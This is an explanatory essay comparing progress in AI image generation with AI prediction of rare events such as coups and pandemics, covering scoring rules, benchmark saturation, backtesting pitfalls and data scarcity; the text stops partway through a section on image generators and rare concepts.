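# Why AI image generation has advanced faster than the prediction of rare events

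## What image generation and rare-event prediction are, and how they came to be contrasted

An image generator is a computer program that turns a written description into a picture, while a forecasting system takes a question about the future and gives a probability. People call both artificial intelligence (AI). Within a few years, generated pictures went from crude to convincing, but many commentators said that the prediction of uncommon events, such as coups and pandemics, had stalled. Those commentators disagree about why, and some observers now deny that it has stalled.

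### What each task asks for

An image generator is a generative model, meaning one that produces new examples resembling those it trained on. For most of their recent history, image generators have used a method called diffusion. One Useful Thing's *The recent history of AI in 32 otters* explains that a diffusion model starts from random static and refines the whole picture at once over dozens of steps, whereas a language model writes one word after another. If someone types "an astronaut riding a horse", a person can judge the result in seconds by checking that it shows an astronaut on a horse and that nothing is badly wrong with details such as the legs. Many different pictures would pass, since the horse may be grey or brown and the scene need not have happened. The blog has run a similar informal test, giving one prompt (an otter on a plane using wifi) to successive image generators and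 letting readers compare the results by eye.

Now suppose the request is "Will the army overthrow the government of Chad in 2027?" The forecaster needs the question, a closing date, a rule for what counts as a coup, and whatever news and history it can find. It returns a probability, perhaps 4%. Nobody can check the forecast until a coup happens or the year ends. Even then, the outcome is only weak evidence of whether 4% was right, because an event with a 4% chance usually doesn't happen but sometimes does. It takes many such forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a poor one.

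Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a July 2026 test of an AI forecasting system built by the company FutureSearch. The system was asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It split the research among several subagents, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%, taking five minutes and costing $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three forecasts could be wrong, and the outcome won't be known until 2040.

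### From social outcomes to revolutions

Much of the contrast goes back to Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University. In a 2019 talk at MIT, *How to recognize AI snake oil*, he sorted uses of AI into three groups. The first was perception, including face recognition, speech-to-text and medical diagnosis from scans, where he saw rapid and genuine progress. The second was automated judgment, including spam filtering, essay grading and hate speech detection, which was imperfect but improving. The third was predicting social outcomes, including who will reoffend, who will do well in a job and which children are at risk, which he called "fundamentally dubious".

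Image generation had only a small place in this scheme, as deepfakes. Narayanan put deepfakes close to perception because the technique used at the time trained one network to make pictures against another that judged them. Narayanan attributed progress in perception to its questions having settled answers: two photographs either show the same person or they do not, so a program with enough data and computing power can learn the difference.

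On social outcomes, the talk relied on a competition in which 457 researchers tried to predict how children's lives would turn out. They had about 13,000 pieces of information on each family, but the best entries did hardly better than a simple linear formula that used four pieces. COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, used 137 facts about a person and was right 65% of the time, compared with 67% for a formula that used only age and number of prior offences. Narayanan concluded that for such outcomes AI was "not substantially better than manual scoring using just a few features".

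This is serious evidence, but it doesn't show that rarity makes prediction hard, because re-arrest, the outcome COMPAS predicted poorly, was common. If police had re-arrested only one defendant in twenty, a tool that answered "no" for everybody would have been right 95% of the time, and comparing 65% with 67% would have been pointless.

Image generation became central to the comparison in 2022. *A sneak peek into the book*, a post on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that Narayanan wrote with the Princeton doctoral student Sayash Kapoor, compared COMPAS with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which had made a viral picture of an astronaut on a horse. Both systems learn patterns from data, and the post asked why AI should be so good at generating images and so bad at prediction. In December 2023 O'Regan, in *AI hope versus hype*, an interview for Princeton, quoted Narayanan's blunt answer that predicting the future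 with AI is hard and "its ability to do that is not improving". The examples of prediction were still job candidates and arrests.

Narayanan and Kapoor organised *AI Snake Oil* (2024) around the distinction between generative AI and predictive AI. Generative AI includes chatbots and image generators, whose progress they called "genuine and remarkable". They use "predictive AI" to mean software that forecasts what will happen to people so that an employer, insurer or court can act on the forecast, and they wrote that it "often does not work at all". They compared using the term "AI" for both to having only the word "vehicle" for bicycles and spacecraft.

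The distinction between generative and predictive AI is useful, but it mixes up the task with the tool. In an interview about Princeton Engineering's *AI Snake Oil*, Kapoor said that generative AI had been improving year after year while predictive AI "is based on decades-old tools". If so, part of the contrast is between newer and older tools, and it doesn't show how well the newer ones would predict. FutureSearch, for example, makes forecasts with a language model, which is a generative model.

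Rare events entered the contrast gradually. The pair's outline of their book, on their newsletter (now AI as Normal Technology), grants that weather prediction has steadily improved but argues that this progress cannot carry over to predicting people's lives, which books and films will be hits, or pandemics. Pandemics are rare, but the other two are included for different reasons. The pair's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute extended these doubts to world events, predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at geopolitical forecasting, but its example was elections, which are held on a schedule.

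The version closest to today's debate is a journalist's summary. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), a magazine column about that essay, credits Narayanan and Kapoor with separating what AI does well from what it will probably continue to do badly, namely "predicting infrequent and surprising events in the future, such as political revolutions". The wording is the columnist's, and it shifts the focus to events with few past cases. Tools like COMPAS fail even though they have plenty of cases to learn from, since courts see thousands of defendants a year. A finding about such tools does not necessarily apply to predicting revolutions, which are rare.

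### Jagged capability

Researchers call an AI model jagged when it excels at one task and fails at a closely related one. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to measure this. The method subtracts the human average from a model's score on each task, then divides by the standard deviation of human scores (their typical spread). The result is how far above or below people the model stands, and it is capped, for instance at three in either direction, so that one extreme result cannot dominate the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these figures across all the tasks, so a model that is equally good, or equally bad, at everything relative to people has an index of zero.

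Their worked example uses two Google models and only two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above expert humans on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below people on a set of visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, improved a little in mathematics and a great deal on the puzzles, where the score rose from 41% to 75%, and the index fell to 0.91. The example shows that a weakness can shrink quickly. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* makes a similar point about image generation, arguing that a single bottleneck can make it seem that AI will never manage a task, until a laboratory fixes it and the whole system improves sharply. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last but allow that it may be temporary.

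The human baseline strongly affects this comparison. Few people can paint a photorealistic astronaut, and none can do it in seconds, so image generators far outperform the average person. Few people can foresee coups either. A model that only matched them would score zero on a scale that measures advantage over humans. That would not be a weakness by human standards, even if its forecasts were useless in practice. The gap between image generation and coup prediction may therefore partly reflect a difference between people's ability to paint and their ability to predict.

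### How forecasters keep score

To tell whether prediction is improving, we need a way to score it. Suppose five out of 100 countries have coups in a given year. The base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs across comparable cases, is 5%. Four forecasters gave probabilities beforehand.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naysayer | 0% for all 100 countries | 0.0500 | infinite |
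| Historian | 5% for all 100 | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| Analyst | 20% for 20 countries, 1.25% for the other 80 | 0.0419 | 0.154 |
| Alarmist | 40% for the analyst's 20, 2.5% for the other 80 | 0.0500 | 0.175 |

Four of the five coups took place in the analyst's group of 20, and one among the remaining 80.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The analyst is well calibrated, because coups occurred in four of the 20 countries given a 20% chance and one of the 80 given 1.25%. The historian is too, because a 5% forecast matches five coups in 100 countries. But the historian cannot tell a shaky regime from a stable one. That ability is called discrimination, and it means giving higher probabilities to cases where the event is more likely. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from an international working group of forecast specialists, treats discrimination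 and calibration as separate properties. The alarmist ranks the countries exactly as the analyst does, and so discriminates equally well, but is poorly calibrated, because the 40% forecasts came true only 20% of the time.

The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the average, over all the countries, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a coup, 0 for none), so lower is better. The naysayer is off by 1 on five countries and by 0 on the other 95, which gives 5/100, or 0.05. The alarmist gets the same score, despite knowing where coups were more likely, which the naysayer did not. All four scores are also much lower than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time. When events are rare, a low Brier score is easy to get and means little unless it is compared with the score from forecasting the base rate every time.

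The log score depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The table shows the natural logarithm with its sign reversed, averaged over the countries, so lower is again better. The penalty for a confident error has no upper limit, so the naysayer, who called five real coups impossible, gets an infinite score. The alarmist now scores better than the historian.

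The choice between the Brier score and a logarithmic score matters when events are rare. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tests AI forecasters on simulated worlds, which can be replayed a thousand times from the same starting point to estimate the true probability of an event. It counts a question as rare when that probability is above zero and no more than 5%. It uses the Brier score for questions in the middle range and a logarithmic score for rare ones. Some arithmetic suggests why. A forecaster who says 5% when the true probability is 1% and another who says 45% when it is 41% both worsen their expected Brier score by 0.0016, even though the first has overstated the probability fivefold. The logarithmic score penalizes the first error more than seven times as heavily as the second.

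Lee and colleagues also measure discrimination directly, as the correlation between a model's forecasts and the true probabilities. Outside a simulation, nobody knows the true probability of a coup, so people usually judge rarity by the base rate. But the base rate can differ from the probability in a particular country. A country in crisis may face a 40% chance of a coup in a year when coups are rare everywhere else.

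Some questions ask for a quantity, such as the height of a river or the number of deaths in a war. For these, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Pick a threshold, say four metres. The forecast implies some probability that the river will stay at or below it, and the river either does or does not, so there is a Brier score for that threshold. CRPS adds up these scores over every possible threshold:

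CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most x, y is what happened, and the bracketed term equals 1 when y is at most x and 0 otherwise. The score therefore covers the whole range of the forecast, including the extremes. *A Hydrologist’s guide to the CRPS*, a memorandum from the European weather centre ECMWF, relates the score to the Brier score and the mean absolute error. If the forecast is a single value with no spread, the CRPS is the distance between that value and y.

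### Three claims and five views

People who complain that AI prediction is stuck may mean that prediction in general has stalled, on elections and inflation figures as much as on coups. Steady improvement on ordinary questions would refute that. They may instead mean only that the prediction of rare events has stalled. A good average score on ordinary questions would not show whether this narrower claim is true, because a forecaster could improve on those questions and still be unable to tell a 1% risk from a 5% one.

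The claim may also mean that rare events can't be predicted at all, which is false as a universal rule. A total solar eclipse reaches any given town about once in several centuries, and astronomers can time it to the second. Anyone defending the claim has to say which rare events can't be predicted, with what information, and what "predict" means. The analyst in the table gave honest probabilities that beat the base rate but did not name next year's coups in advance, which is a success or a failure depending on the definition.

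Five views compete to explain or dispute the contrast. The first is that the gap is partly a matter of measurement, because image models quickly reach top scores on their tests, while rare events yield too few results to show whether forecasters are improving. The second is that far more data exists on captioned pictures than on rare events such as coups. The third is that developers get faster feedback on images, because they can see a bad picture at once but must wait months or years to learn that a forecast was bad. Narayanan and Kapoor stress irreducible uncertainty, which is the uncertainty about an outcome that even the best model could not remove with the information available. The fifth view rejects the premise that prediction has stalled. Its supporters cite results such as those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on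 ForecastBench*, from July 2026, in which several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

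## The view that the gap is partly a matter of measurement

According to the measurement view, part of the gap between the two fields exists because progress is easier to see in image generation. Anyone who gives the same prompt to this year's image generator and last year's can see which picture is better. But a year without a coup in Chad barely helps to decide between a 4% forecast and a 2% one, so a forecaster could get much better at predicting rare events and its usual scores would hardly change.

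On this view, people read too much into the scores for both skills, even if the skills have improved unequally. They think image generation is nearly finished because its scores are close to the maximum its tests allow, and that rare-event prediction is stuck because its scores barely change.

### How researchers score pictures

For years the standard measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it to evaluate generative adversarial networks (GANs), the paired networks that came before diffusion models. FID compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image classifier called Inception-V3 turns every picture into a list of numbers that describe its visual features. The tester then computes, for each set, the mean of those lists and their covariance, which describes how the numbers vary together.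 *Generative AIBIM* (2023), a paper on structural design, gives the formula as:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Here μ is the mean, Σ is the covariance, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the subscripts r and g stand for real and generated images. Two sets with the same mean and covariance score zero, and a lower score is better.

FID does not measure whether an image matches its prompt. If a generator swapped its pictures of horses and bicycles, giving each to the people who had asked for the other, its score would not suffer. FID is also noisy. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same image model 25 times, changing only the random numbers used in training, and scored ten batches of pictures from each version. The scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69, and a difference of half a point can be enough to reorder a published ranking. They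 advise treating differences below about 1.3% as inconclusive.

A more serious fault is that FID can conflict with human judgment. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) compared it with the judgments of more than 1,000 paid participants, who gave 207,000 responses on the realism of images from 41 models. The images that most often fooled people almost always came from diffusion models, yet GANs often had better FID scores. FID, the standard measure, was therefore undervaluing the kind of model behind the boom in image generation. One likely reason, discussed in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), is that Inception-V3 was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and its features can give misleading results on other material, such as human faces.

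*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tests whether a picture shows what the prompt asked for. Its 553 prompts range from a single object to two objects in two specified colours. An object detector outlines each object, and software then checks the number of objects and their relative positions. A second program classifies the colour of each object after greying out the background. A picture passes only if everything is right. The automatic results matched human judgements 83% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 88% of the time. The best model in 2023 scored 0.61 out of 1 and put two objects in the right positions only 13% of the time.

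Ghosh and colleagues generated four images per prompt for GenEval because commercial services did the same to give users a choice. That choice makes image generators seem more reliable in everyday use than they are. If a generator is right half the time and its failures are independent, at least one of four images will be correct about 94% of the time, and the user keeps that one. GenEval averages all four images, so this advantage affects public impressions of the technology but not its GenEval scores. Forecasters have no such advantage, because they can't submit four probabilities for an event and keep the best one once the outcome is known.

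Preference arenas also compare image models by popular vote. A visitor sees two images made from the same prompt and picks one, and the site converts the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. An Elo rating has no maximum, so it can't saturate as a percentage can, but it shows only which models people prefer, not what mistakes the models make. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) found that arena ratings mostly agreed with its own test of difficult instructions. The exception was Google's Nano Banana Pro, which followed those instructions better than any other dedicated image model but ranked only in the middle of three arenas.

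### When a test runs out of room

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports 23,226 human judgments of pictures that eight models made for the original GenEval, and introduces a harder test. The table covers six of the models, given the prompts as written.

| Model | Year | GenEval, automatic (%) | GenEval, human (%) | GenEval 2, human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 2.5 |
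| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 53.5 | 56.6 | 4.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 2024 | 69.6 | 77.0 | 14.3 |
| Flux.1-dev | 2024 | 62.9 | 73.1 | 15.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 81.4 | 92.4 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2025 | 75.4 | 93.1 | 31.0 |

By human judgment, success on the original prompts rose from 42.5% to 93.1% in about three years. That is strong evidence of real progress, since the prompts stayed the same and people did the marking. The automatic checker recorded a smaller rise and ranked Gemini below Qwen-Image, though people did not. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, meaning that the checker stayed the same while the pictures changed. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on steering image generators, reports a similar result. The language model GPT-5.5 checked 227 pictures that GenEval had marked as failures and judged that 190 of them matched the prompt.

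Current generators usually expand a short prompt into a detailed one before generating an image. With that step, the four best models in the human study scored between 94.8% and 96.7%. This is benchmark saturation, which happens when leading systems score so close to a test's maximum that the test no longer separates them. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) notes the same problem in language models, where the MMLU exam stopped distinguishing the leaders once they passed 90%.

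When a benchmark saturates, its progress curve flattens near the top, so continuing improvement looks like a slowdown. The high scores also suggest that models have mastered the skill, when they have mastered only the test. With expanded prompts, Flux.1-dev scored 95.3% on GenEval and Qwen-Image scored 94.8%, which makes them look nearly perfect and about equally good. On GenEval 2, Flux.1-dev scored 29.5% and Qwen-Image scored 35.8%.

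The harder test differs mainly in asking for more things at once. Each of its 800 prompts has between three and ten elements (objects, attributes and relations), and a picture passes only if all of them are right. Qwen-Image got 85.3% of the elements right. If its errors were independent, it would get 62% of three-element prompts completely right and 20% of ten-element ones, for an average of 38% across the whole test, close to the 35.8% that people measured. Scores on the longest prompts fell more steeply than this, with the leading models near zero. Still, the calculation shows that the same level of skill can produce a high or a very low score, depending on how many elements each prompt contains.

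### What image generators still get wrong

Hu and colleagues went further, using AI tools to help write 801 prompts that are as hard as possible to draw but still easy to verify. Examples include a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, and 23 dice that add up to 131. A picture counts only if it meets every hard requirement. Nano Banana Pro, the best dedicated image model, scored 23.9%. It did best at rendering text (41.5%) and worst at real-world knowledge (10.5%), with spatial reasoning (11.2%) and physical consistency (13.1%) not much better. Kamath and colleagues likewise found that models struggle with counting, spatial relations and verbs such as "chasing". Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) report in *FineGRAIN* that generators often fail to draw the right number of objects in the right colours.

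OpenAI's image models are still improving on these prompts. GPT-Image-1, released in 2025, scored 5.2%, and GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9% in 2026, though most of the gain came in areas such as text, and world knowledge rose only from 3.9% to 6.8%. Many of the remaining errors lie in working out what to draw. When a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose to 33.0% overall and from 6.5% to 55.8% on prompts that hide a calculation, but its spatial reasoning did not improve. The prompts are extreme by design, so these figures don't show how well a generator handles ordinary requests.

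Scoring images is getting harder too. On 117 of the difficult questions, an AI judge that only looked at the picture agreed with people 68.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 91.5% when the judge first drew boxes and guide lines on the image to help it count dice or extend a compass needle. But people can fix a faulty image test by looking at the pictures again, whereas they can't rerun 2024 to find out whether a 4% forecast was right.

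### What a 1% event does to the score

If an event has a true probability of 1%, a forecaster who always answers 0% is off by 1 in one case out of a hundred and right in the rest, for an expected Brier score of 0.01 × 1² = 0.0100. A forecaster who always answers 1% has an expected score of 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099. Knowing the exact risk, instead of calling the event impossible, improves the score by 0.0001.

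| Forecast for a 1% event | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01000 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.00998 | 0.070 |
| 1% | 0.00990 | 0.056 |
| 5% | 0.01150 | 0.081 |

In the Brier column, a 5% forecast even ranks below a 0% forecast. That order could be disastrous for someone deciding whether to buy insurance. The log score ranks the 0% forecast last, and it also separates forecasts of 0.1% and 1%, a tenfold difference that barely changes the Brier score.

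Even with a better score, a tester must wait for many questions to resolve. If the true probability is 1%, it takes about 1,600 independent questions for the Brier advantage of a 1% forecast over a 0% forecast to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Separating 0.1% from 1% takes about 2,000 questions with the Brier score and about 1,100 with the log score.

Coups are more common than that, but the number of countries is limited. In the example of 100 countries and five coups a year, the analyst gave a 20% chance to each of 20 shaky regimes. Suppose that ten of them face a 30% risk and the other ten a 10% risk, and that an upgraded model can tell them apart. That would be a valuable advance, but even if coups in different countries are independent, it would take about 12 years of outcomes for the upgrade's expected lead in Brier score to reach two standard errors.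 Hu and colleagues, by contrast, could compare four generations of OpenAI's image models on the same 801 prompts without waiting for future events.

### Traps in testing AI forecasters

Most forecasting tests mix rare events with ordinary questions, which further hides how well a forecaster predicts the rare ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin-flip questions gets a Brier score of 0.125. One that knows only the base rate of the rare events, but improves its score on the coin-flip questions from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a better overall score of about 0.10. A laboratory that selects models by average Brier score would choose the second forecaster.

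Calibration can also mislead. Paleka and colleagues describe a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. A forecast that gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else is far more informative. But it looks worse calibrated, because 20% of the favourites won when the forecast gave each a 10% chance.

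Researchers often avoid waiting by backtesting, which means asking a model about past events that it supposedly doesn't know about. The choice of questions can give away the answers. If someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, a tester in 2025 could have marked the question only if she had died. Paleka and colleagues found that a model could deduce the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another in this way. Search engines can also reveal what happened later. A search for "Wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. That result would give a hint to a model being tested on whether it could have foreseen the pandemic.

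The choice of questions adds its own bias. News reports tend to cover things that happened, so questions written from old news can be very specific, such as one about a body in a trash can on a named street in Detroit. Such rare events are therefore overrepresented in the dataset. Other datasets draw heavily on one subject. In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, half the questions came from a single database of armed conflict. Errors in the recorded answers also matter more for rare events. In one set of automatically written questions, 1 to 5% of the answers were wrong. For events with a 1% base rate, even a 1% error rate would produce about as many false "yes" answers as real ones.

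Comparing models with the base rate removes some of this confusion. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six language models 3,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket, with no access to search. On questions settled after June 2025, four Claude models had error scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored about 0.216, so the best model cut the error by 15%. The smaller of two Qwen models did worse than the base rate, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.1.

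Li and colleagues also split the Brier score into calibration error, minus a term for discrimination, plus a term that depends only on the base rate. For a 1% event that last term is 0.0099, so a perfect forecast would improve on the base-rate forecast by only that much. The 15% reduction that the best Claude model achieved would be 0.0015.

The study is weak evidence that AI forecasting in general has stalled. Li and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 that could not look anything up, and did not compare their forecasts with the market's own prices. The study is even weaker evidence about rare events, because a base-rate score of 0.216 implies that the less common answer came up about 32% of the time.

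### Grading only the disasters

Outside research, people tend to judge forecasters after a catastrophe. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why this is a mistake. After the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The country's supreme court cleared them in 2015. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press celebrated the economists who had predicted it. In both cases, few people considered the forecasts made in years when nothing happened.

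Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes that varied around an average of zero with a standard deviation of 1. A third of the variance came from a signal that a skilled forecaster could know, and the rest was noise. Of the three forecasters, the perfect one knew the signal, the ignorant one always predicted the average, and the extremist always added 2.5 to the perfect forecast.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
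|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Ignorant | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist performs very badly over all outcomes but looks like the best of the three when only the highest 5% of outcomes are considered. The same reversal occurs when probabilistic forecasts are scored with CRPS or the log score. The problem is starker for yes-or-no events, because a forecaster graded only on the coups that took place would score best by forecasting a 100% chance of a coup in every country every year.

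Evaluators can safely select cases by the forecast, for example by taking every country that received at least a 20% chance of a coup and counting the coups. Lerch and colleagues also favour weighted scores, which stress extreme outcomes but keep every case in the average, so that false alarms still count against the forecaster. A version of CRPS that counted only thresholds above 1.64, where the top 5% begins, gave the extremist a much worse score (0.575) than the perfect forecaster (0.018). But the ignorant forecaster scored 0.019, so the weighted score barely separated full knowledge of the signal from none.

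The distortion is worst for events that are hard to predict and fades as the signal gets stronger. So neither a list of recent shocks that AI failed to foresee nor one celebrated warning is good evidence of whether it can assess risk. Judging that also requires the forecasts for all the occasions when nothing happened.

### How much of the gap measurement explains

Much of people's confidence about the gap comes from how progress is measured. Image generation seems close to finished partly because people judge it by easy prompts and saturated tests. People who think rare-event prediction has not improved are often relying on average scores that could not have shown an improvement, or on a few memorable failures.

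Measurement can't explain away the progress in images, though. People who graded images for the same GenEval prompts by hand found that the success rate had more than doubled, and if anything the automatic scores understated the gain. Nor does an imprecise test imply that forecasters have undetected skill, since a score too coarse to show that a model has become better at predicting coups would also fail to show that it has become worse.

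The obstacle also varies considerably between kinds of event. Coups and pandemics are rare, and no scoring rule can make them more frequent. But a tester can pool thousands of unrelated unlikely events, and Li and colleagues had more than 600,000 resolved markets to draw from. Simulated worlds such as those of ForecastBench-Sim also supply estimates of the true probabilities. If forecasters still show no skill under those conditions, measurement does not explain the failure.

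Measurement problems explain least about the failures that first made people pessimistic about prediction. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, did no better than a formula with two inputs, and researchers could see this clearly because court records gave them plenty of outcomes to check its predictions against.

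## The view that data makes the difference

Even a perfect test of forecasters would not explain why coups are so hard for AI systems to predict. On the data view, they are hard to predict because there have been too few to learn from. Developers can train an image generator on billions of captioned pictures, but even an enormous archive of political history contains only the coups that have taken place. Adding records of more years without coups would not increase that number.

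*LAION-5B* (2022) shows how much material was available when image generation took off. It describes an open dataset of 5.85 billion images, each paired with a text, 2.32 billion of them in English. Nobody had to label the pictures by hand, because the text came with them. The dataset's creators used it to replicate and fine-tune several well-known models, including the image generator Stable Diffusion. By comparison, the dataset in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) covers every pair of countries in every year since the Second World War but has only 1,042 cases of a pair at war, fewer than one for every two million English captions in LAION-5B.

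### How a diffusion model learns from a picture

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out a training procedure for diffusion models that takes only a few lines. The computer repeats these steps:

1. Pick a picture, x₀, at random from the training set.
2. Pick a noise level, t, at random from 1 to 1,000.
3. Draw random noise, ε, with one number for every colour value in the picture.
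4. Mix the two to make a noisy picture, xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε.
5. Give the noisy picture and the noise level to a neural network, which predicts the noise.
6. Compare the prediction with the real noise, value by value, and adjust the network slightly to shrink the squared error.

The number ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest. At level 250, the formula multiplies the picture by about 0.72 and the noise by 0.69, so a person could still make out the subject. At level 1,000, it multiplies the picture by 0.006, which leaves almost pure static.

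Learning to predict the noise in a picture teaches the network what pictures look like, because it can't otherwise separate the two. It learns fine texture from slightly noisy pictures and overall layout from very noisy ones. To make a new picture, the computer removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. A text-to-image model also receives the caption during training, so it learns which shapes and colours go with which words.

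A network can learn a lot from a single picture. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, and each training step checks the network's prediction for every one of them. When the same picture is used again, it has different noise at a different level, so the network has a new problem to solve.

Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so the number of bits needed to describe a picture is a fairer measure of its information than its 196,608 colour values. For pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, Ho and colleagues put this at 1.78 bits per colour value, or about 5,500 bits a picture, leaving out differences too faint to see.

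A country-year (one country in one year) gives one yes-or-no answer about whether a coup happened. If coups occur in 5% of country-years, that answer carries 0.29 bits on average. A "no" carries only 0.07 bits because it is the expected answer, while a "yes" carries 4.3 bits.

This comparison exaggerates the difference. Many of the 5,500 bits describe details such as where a shadow falls, and the data for a country-year include news reports, prices and election results as well as whether a coup occurred. A model can learn a lot from that material, much as weather models learn from decades of dense measurements. But there is still little evidence of how such conditions lead to a coup.

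### Why the number of events matters more than the number of records

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, estimates the probability p of an event from a weighted sum of facts about each record. King and Zeng explain that the precision of the weights depends on the sum of p(1 − p) over all the records. A record with an even chance of the event adds 0.25 to that sum, while one with a 1-in-10,000 chance adds about 0.0001, so records in which the event was very unlikely do little to make the weights more precise.

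If a model estimates only the event's overall rate, p, from n records, the standard error of the log-odds (the typical size of its chance error) is 1/√(np(1 − p)).

| Records | Events | Standard error of the log-odds | 95% range for the event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0.002 | 49.9% to 50.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 82 to 122 per million |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.82 to 1.22 per million |
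| 400 | 200 | 0.10 | 45% to 55% |

A million records with 100 events give about the same standard error for the log-odds of the event as 400 records split evenly between events and non-events. Adding another 99 million records with no events lowers the estimated rate but leaves its relative uncertainty almost unchanged.

The estimate for the rare event has the smaller margin of error in percentage points, but an insurer setting a premium needs to distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 5,000.

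The overall rate is also the easiest to estimate. To distinguish between countries, a forecaster has to divide the same events among different kinds of country. If 100 coups fall evenly into 20 kinds of regime, each kind has five, the standard error rises to about 0.45, and each kind's true risk could plausibly be 2.4 times higher or lower than the estimate.

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved a general version of this result. As an event becomes rarer and the dataset grows, the error in the model's weights shrinks with the square root of the number of events, however many records there are. In one simulation, Wang raised the number of records from 1,000 to 1,000,000 while making the event rarer, so the average number of events rose only from 20 to 160. The mean squared error of the estimated effect fell about ninefold, which is close to the eightfold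 rise in events, although the number of records rose a thousandfold.

Researchers can therefore discard most nonevents. King and Zeng's full dataset had 303,814 records, many of them for pairs of countries, such as Burkina Faso and St Lucia, that have little to do with each other and no realistic prospect of war. They recommend keeping every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, then correcting the estimates for the sampling. This could save about 99% of the variable costs of collecting data, and researchers could spend the money on better information about each case to improve forecasts without waiting for more wars.

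Their 1,042 cases probably overstate the evidence, too, because a war that lasts five years or draws in several countries counts several times.

The data view has limits, however. A rare outcome can still provide many examples. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, used a hospital dataset in which only 1.85% of 3.7 million blood-sugar readings were dangerously low, but that still came to about 68,000 events. Having many examples doesn't guarantee good predictions either; COMPAS, for example, predicted reoffending poorly. A shortage of examples does most harm when there is no good theory to take their place. Astronomers can time the next eclipse without a large collection of past ones because they know the laws of motion.

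### Image generators also struggle with rare things

If the data view is right, image generators should do worse on things that rarely appear in their training pictures. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues tested this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024). They took 4,029 concepts from 27 existing tests and counted how often each appeared in both picture and caption in five training sets. They then compared those counts with the performance of 34 models, of which 24 were image generators and 10 were versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

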